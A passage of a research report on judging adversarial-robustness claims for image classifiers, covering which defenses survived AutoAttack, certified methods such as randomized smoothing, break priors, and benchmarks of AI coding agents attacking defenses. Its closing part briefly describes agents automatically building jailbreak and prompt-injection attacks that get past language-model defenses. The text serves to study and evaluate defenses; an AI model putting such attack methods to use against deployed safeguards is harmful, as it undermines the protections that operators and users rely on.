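People often have to judge a new defense before any outsider has attacked it. The cases above suggest six features to look for: training runs a fresh attack against the current weights, the finished model needs no added step, its gradients are useful to an attacker, the threat model is stated exactly, the claim is modest, and the weights are public. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks with the same settings on all their deterministic networks, so their results allow a rough test of these features.

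### The features on 28 networks

Croce and Hein's main results include 28 CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 or 0.031. AutoAttack refuted the claims of ten of them but not the other 18. The counts below were calculated for this report from Croce and Hein's figures, using cut-offs also chosen for this report. Gradients count as useful if APGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss, came within 10 points of the full AutoAttack. The last row turned out to matter, though it isn't one of the six features.

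| Feature | Claims that held with it | Claims that held without it |
|---|---|---|
| Close relative of PGD training | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Useful gradients | 17 of 19 | 1 of 9 |
| Claim below 50% | 9 of 12 | 9 of 16 |
| Public weights | 14 of 23 | 4 of 5 |
| Exact threat model | 18 of 28 | no such networks |
| No added step in use | 18 of 28 | 1 of 7 randomized versions |
| Accuracy on unaltered images below 88% | 17 of 19 | 1 of 9 |

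Close variants of PGD training are the only type of defense in which every network survived. Two conditions together predict survival: the training attack must search for the changes that most disturb the current model's output, and the model's gradients must lead the attack to those changes. Running a fresh attack during training isn't enough, since at least seven of the ten refuted networks were trained that way. In five of those seven, the attack had a different aim or the labels were changed, and the other two combined adversarial training with a new loss or with k-WTA layers.

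Useful gradients predict survival almost as well, although the test is partly circular because AutoAttack is used both to measure the gap and to decide whether a defense survived. There were two exceptions. The network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* had almost useless cross-entropy gradients, but its designers had tested it well enough to make an accurate claim. The network trained to have gradients that look like natural images had useful gradients, since APGD with cross-entropy cut its accuracy to 2.1%, but its designers had claimed 15.5%. A claim can fail because the gradients make a reasonable attack ineffective, or because the designers used a poor attack on a network with good gradients.

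Modest claims were only slightly more likely to hold up. The three lowest, between 15.5% and 32.3%, all fell below 1%, while Carmon and colleagues' claim of 62.5% lost only three points. Public weights didn't help a claim survive either, which is unsurprising because they make a network easier to attack. They are useful because a failed attack on the real network is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a copy. Conference acceptance was also a poor guide, since eight of the ten refuted networks came from accepted papers.

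All 28 networks have an exact threat model, so this feature can't distinguish between them. An exact threat model makes a claim testable, but not necessarily true. None of the 28 adds a step at inference, so the comparison in the row for that feature comes from the randomized defenses. Seven versions of these defenses add noise, rebuild the image or nudge it towards more probable images, and only the claim for the ensemble of noisy networks survived.

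High accuracy on unaltered images is a good warning sign. Eight of the nine networks above 88% had refuted claims, and the exception, from Carmon and colleagues, had about 500,000 extra training images. This fits the earlier linear example, in which a robust model has to ignore some useful evidence. A defense that seems to avoid the resulting loss of accuracy needs an explanation. But the 88% cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and it is already out of date, because networks trained on millions of synthetic images now exceed 93%. It is fairer to compare a defense with an adversarially trained network that had the same data.

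### Cases that separate the features

The defense that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training ran a new attack on every batch, but the encoding made that attack miss many adversarial examples. Repeating an attack throughout training helps only if the attack works on the model being trained.

Adversarial logit pairing had more in its favor. It needed no added step, it set an exact limit on the size of the attacker's changes, its training attack was iterative and ran against the current weights, and its designers released a trained network. An attack still cut that network's accuracy to 0.6%. The main warning sign in the paper was that the training attack aimed for one chosen wrong label instead of looking for the allowed change that most increased the loss.

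Curvature regularization trains on no adversarial examples, yet later attacks lowered the robust accuracy claimed for its two networks by less than three percentage points each. Both networks were still less robust than the PGD-trained network of 2017, so the features that make a robustness claim accurate differ somewhat from those that make a network robust.

Cascade training's 15% claim held in 2018 mainly because it was so low, and a later attack on a different cascade network makes even that result doubtful.

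A reader of a paper can check the aim of the training attack immediately, and the gradients with a few hours of testing. Those two checks separate most of these cases.

### What a certificate proves

Certified methods, by contrast, survive because their claims rest on a proof, which a cleverer attack can't refute. The claims can still be wrong if there are errors in the proof, the code or the assumptions.

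One family of methods tracks the range of values that each part of a network could take. Suppose two inputs, a and b, can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes a − b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and another computes a + b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If a third unit adds the two results, interval bound propagation gives it a range from 0.6 to 1.4. But the sum is just 2a, which can only lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The bound is valid but too wide because the method treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on the same inputs. The excess can grow from layer to layer until the ranges for different labels overlap, and then the method can't prove that the predicted label stays the same.

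Designers can train a network to keep these ranges narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this restricts the architecture and takes more time and memory as the network grows. They describe a faster alternative that bounds how quickly a network's output can change anywhere, but it often certifies smaller changes than randomized smoothing does.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The certificate covers every change whose ℓ2 size is smaller than

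r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the classifier gives the winning label under noise, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so r = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Of all the boundaries that give the winning label 90% of the original cloud, the worst for the defender is a flat one at right angles to the change, 1.28σ from the cloud's center. With that boundary, the label's share after the change is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. At d = 0.32, the boundary passes through the center of the moved cloud and the share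 is 50%. Any smaller change keeps the share above 50%. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or gradients, so it holds however the attacker finds the change.

Nobody can measure p₁ exactly, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the certified radius is limited. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p₁ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius rises only to about 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes but makes the image harder to recognize.

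Randomized smoothing adds a random step at inference, as many failed defenses do, and it is the clearest reason not to assume that a defense with an added step will break. The failed defenses seemed robust because the step disrupted the attacks used to test them, whereas the robustness claimed for smoothing is limited to what its formula proves.

### How certificates fall short

The radius of 0.32 is an ℓ2 distance, while 8/255, or about 0.03, limits the change to each pixel value, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Within the ℓ2 radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by the full 0.32. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is √3072, or about 55, times that amount. The certificate therefore covers the full ℓ∞ ball only up to about 1.5/255. Covering the ball at 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

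Rounding can also make a certificate false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the proofs treat numbers as exact while computers store them with limited precision. Suppose a verifier calculates that the correct label must lead by at least 0.0000001, but its rounding errors add up to 0.0000003. The true lead could then be negative, which would make the certificate false. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every bound in the cautious direction. Smoothing has a further problem, also fixable, because its implementation must account for the computer's imperfect random noise.

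Cullen and colleagues are more concerned about how people interpret certificates, and argue that current guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that the label won't change for nearby images, but the label can still be wrong. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, with an estimated probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.25, this useless classifier would certify every image to a radius of about 0.17. Adversarial examples can also be certified, and an attacker who can see the radius can use it to rule out nearby images that aren't worth trying.

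This criticism applies to a deployed system, which receives the image after the attacker has changed it and has no correct label to check against. If the model labeled the original image correctly and that label was certified for changes up to r, the attacker can't alter the label within r. But the operator can't tell from the altered image's certificate whether that was the case. The criticism doesn't affect certified accuracy on a test set, which counts an image only if the model's label is both correct and certified.

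Real attackers may also ignore the certified limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.32 would cover few of those changes. Small perturbations still matter when the deception depends on the image looking normal. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial image-reading models, argue that a user who trusts such a model gets no hint that it has mistaken the image for a different one.

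### NIST's three resilient classes

NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defense that have proven resilient. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check a network's behavior over a whole range of inputs. NIST doesn't include detecting adversarial examples, which it considers about as difficult as building a robust classifier.

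The limits NIST lists include that randomized smoothing typically certifies only some test images, and that formal verification scales poorly and supports only some network operations. NIST still calls the design of accurate models that resist these attacks an open problem.

The list agrees with most of the cases, but "adversarial training" is too broad a label for setting a break prior. NIST says stronger training attacks produce more resilient models, which helps explain single-step training's failures. This claim doesn't distinguish PGD training's close relatives from variants such as feature scattering, which also generate new images throughout training and lost more than 20 points.

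NIST's list is longer than the one in Carlini's 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, which named adversarial training as the first class of effective defenses and left the second blank. Carlini also borrowed a comparison from David Evans that shows how much weaker a standard "resilient" is in machine learning than in cryptography. Cryptographers design for an attack success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, about half of attacks succeed against a good defense, and people call it broken when all of them do.

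### Break priors from AutoAttack's results

A break prior is the probability, set before any independent attack, that a later attack will refute a defense's claim. One simple way to set it starts by treating every refutation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform Beta prior. If attackers then refute k of n claims for similar defenses, the expected rate for the next one is

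(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no data this gives 50%. With no refutations in 15 claims it gives 1/17, or about 6%, instead of an overconfident zero.

The first five rows of the table use AutoAttack's results, grouped as before. Croce and Hein did not calculate these probabilities, so the groupings and percentages are this report's own. The last two rows cover the ICLR 2018 inference-time defenses with comparable claims and the detectors attacked in 2017 and 2021.

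| Type of defense | Refuted | Break prior | Counting each paper once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of PGD training | 0 of 15 | 6% | 0 of 15: 6% |
| Changed training attack or labels | 5 of 5 | 86% | 4 of 4: 83% |
| Other ideas | 7 of 11 | 62% | 5 of 8: 60% |
| Randomized defenses | 7 of 9 | 73% | 2 of 3: 60% |
| All 49 deterministic networks | 13 of 49 | 27% | 10 of 32: 32% |
| Inference-time defenses, ICLR 2018 | 5 of 5 | 86% | 5 of 5: 86% |
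| Detectors | 14 of 14 evaded | 94% | 11 of 11: 92% |

The close relatives include the 14 networks in the feature comparison and one trained for a limit of 4/255. Their break prior is 6% with or without that last network. The network that combines PGD training with a replacement for cross-entropy is harder to classify. Moving it from "other ideas" to the changed variants would bring the variants to 6 of 6, for a break prior of 88%, and lower the prior for "other ideas" to 58%.

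The pooled figure of 27% is wrong for almost everyone who might use it. It is more than four times the figure for a close relative of PGD training and less than a third of the figure for an inference-time defense. If a conference accepted ten new defenses of each kind, the pooled prior would predict five or six refuted claims among the 20, without indicating which. The priors by type would predict about nine, nearly all among the inference-time defenses.

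The pooled figure also depends on which defenses were in the sample. Across all datasets and limits, 29 of the 49 networks are close relatives of PGD training, and AutoAttack refuted none of their claims. The average would have been much higher if the sample had included more preprocessing defenses.

### Biases in the priors

The refutation rates of 6% for the close relatives and 86% for the changed variants are imprecise because both groups are small. The same calculation gives a 5% chance that the true rate is above 17% for the close relatives, and a 5% chance that it is below 61% for the changed variants. The two ranges are still far from overlapping.

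A more serious bias is that whoever chose the groups already knew the results, and could easily have decided afterwards that a failed method had changed the training attack too much. Grouping together all networks that used some form of adversarial training takes less judgment. At least 23 of the 31 CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ limits used it, and AutoAttack refuted eight of their claims, which gives a prior of 36%. The difference between 36% and 6% depends entirely on recognizing a close relative, so a figure closer to 36% is better for someone who can't.

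The prior for close relatives also depends on the 10-point threshold for refutation. One close relative, trained by Rice and colleagues for CIFAR-100, lost 9.15 points and narrowly avoided refutation. With a 5-point threshold, MMA's claim on CIFAR-10 would also count as refuted, and the prior would double to about 12%.

Attackers don't choose targets at random. They may prefer defenses that look suspicious, which raises the apparent failure rate, or defenses with working public code, which may lower it. The 2018 study is less exposed to this problem because it covered every accepted paper that met its criteria. The same is true of the first detector study, which took the first seven papers on the subject. Both found very high failure rates, so selection alone doesn't explain the results for inference-time defenses.

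Some defenses have also been attacked with more effort than others. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every deterministic network, but those attacks work better on some networks than on others. It reduced k-WTA's accuracy to 18.5%, while attacks designed for k-WTA reduced it to 0.16%. An "other idea" that survived AutoAttack might still fall to an attack designed for it, so 62% could be too low. The close relatives are less likely to fall this way because researchers keep testing new attacks on them.

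The last problem is that the priors become outdated. Since 2020, many designers have run AutoAttack before publishing, so running it again would refute few of their claims. A prior for newer defenses has to be based on stronger or adaptive attacks, whose results are harder to compare across defenses.

### Later defenses

Results published after 2020 partially test these priors. Adversarially trained networks without extra components did even better than predicted. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the largest later correction to any of their scores is 0.13 points. This test was easier than the one the 2019 networks faced, because the designers of the later networks generally had AutoAttack available.

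Attacks also refuted the claims of four later inference-time defenses. DiffPure lost 24 points, GDMP more than 51, and DISCO and Ensemble everything everywhere more than 45 each. Adding them to the five from 2018 gives nine refutations in nine claims and raises the break prior from 86% to 91%. Their attackers didn't pick them at random either, so the increase deserves some skepticism. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, concludes that diffusion-based purification collapses once attackers compute gradients correctly and sample enough random runs, and recommends at least 50 draws per evaluation. It cites one group's attacks as evidence instead of running its own, and that group's best-known attack doesn't stay within the ℓ∞ limit.

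The priors are less reliable for defenses that add something to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse and the Neural ODE block disrupted gradients, which suggests a high break prior, yet later attacks lowered the four claimed accuracies by only 2 to 7 points. Those attacks did eliminate the improvement over the original network, as also happened with mixup inference, PixelDefend and noise injection. It therefore makes sense to give a combined defense two break priors, a low one for the base network's accuracy if it comes from ordinary PGD training and a high one for the claimed gain.

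Even this can overstate a defense's robustness. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their designers had trained the network through the component that disrupted the attack. Splitting the claim works best when the base network already existed and has been tested separately.

### Revising a prior after a failed attack

When an independent attack fails, the probability that the claim is wrong should fall, but how much depends on the attack. Let the detection rate d be the chance that this attack would refute the claim if some practical attack could. Taking the break prior as the chance that such an attack exists, the update is simple in terms of odds:

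revised odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

An inference-time defense with an 86% prior probability of having a refutable claim has odds of 6 to 1. If experts spend weeks on an adaptive attack with an assumed detection rate of 90% and fail, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, or 38%. If a quick attack with an assumed detection rate of 25% fails, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

| Prior used | Before the attack | After a quick attack fails | After a thorough attack fails |
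|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of PGD training | 6% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Inference-time defense | 86% | 82% | 38% |
| Pooled | 27% | 22% | 4% |

After one thorough attack fails, someone who started from the pooled figure would be almost sure the inference-time defense works, but someone who started from the figure for its type would still want a second thorough attack. If that also failed, the chance that the defense can be broken would fall from 38% to about 6%, but only if the two attacks could fail for different reasons. A second attack that uses the same faulty gradient as the first adds little evidence.

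The detection rates in the table are assumptions, and a good estimate requires testing the attack on defenses already known to be broken. The rate can be low, as DiffPure shows. DiffPure kept 81% accuracy under BPDA, well above its designers' claim, but another attack later brought it below 47%.

### Attacks by AI agents

Language models that write and run code may make detection rates easier to measure, because one agent can attack many defenses with the same instructions and budget. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to one preprint site over ten years and selected 211 diverse defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course.

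The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in a standard form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single gradient step work on 13, and succeeded with an iterative attack on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified defenses, so untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow.

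Where the agents produced results, those results follow the familiar pattern. Across the models tested, the best attacks reduced BAARD, a detector from 2023, from 94% to 0%, and one version of SABRE, a filtering defense from 2024, from 99.8% to 3.1%. Three forms of adversarial training, TRADES, AWP and MART, kept between 57% and 62%. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against a method, since their implementation may have simplified the method or used poor settings.

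The agents' failures are even weaker evidence. The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke in 2020: k-WTA, mixup inference, EMPIR, error-correcting codes, the replacement for cross-entropy, and Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The agents succeeded against only k-WTA and mixup inference, a detection rate of about 33%. That is not far above the 25% assumed earlier for a quick attack, though six defenses are too few for a precise estimate. The best agent left Ensemble everything everywhere with 83.7% accuracy, while people had reduced it to 11.3%. Even on TRADES, where gradients work well, the agents' best result was about four points worse than AutoAttack's.

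Agents improved within the same year. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses by itself, and that the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

Work on language-model defenses suggests the same. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of existing attacks and a fixed computing budget, then let them propose, test and improve new ones without human help. The new attacks beat more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaking and prompt injection. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attack that adapts to the defense got past four of five prompt-injection defenses that had withstood fixed attacks. The exception was Progent, and *AutoDojo* found that defenses built into the surrounding system were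 among those that gave real protection.

Automated attacks could reduce two of the biases in the break priors, because an agent can attack every defense instead of only the suspicious ones, and can spend the same budget on each. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, so there is little reason to leave any out. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal tests. An agent that can't run old code will make old defenses look strong, and one that can't repair gradients will do the same for defenses that mask them. Designers will also run the same agents before publishing, as they now run AutoAttack, and keep the designs that pass. A report of a failed agent attack would therefore be more useful if it included how often the same agent breaks defenses of the same type that are already known to be broken. Readers could then calculate how much the failed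 attack should raise their confidence in the defense.
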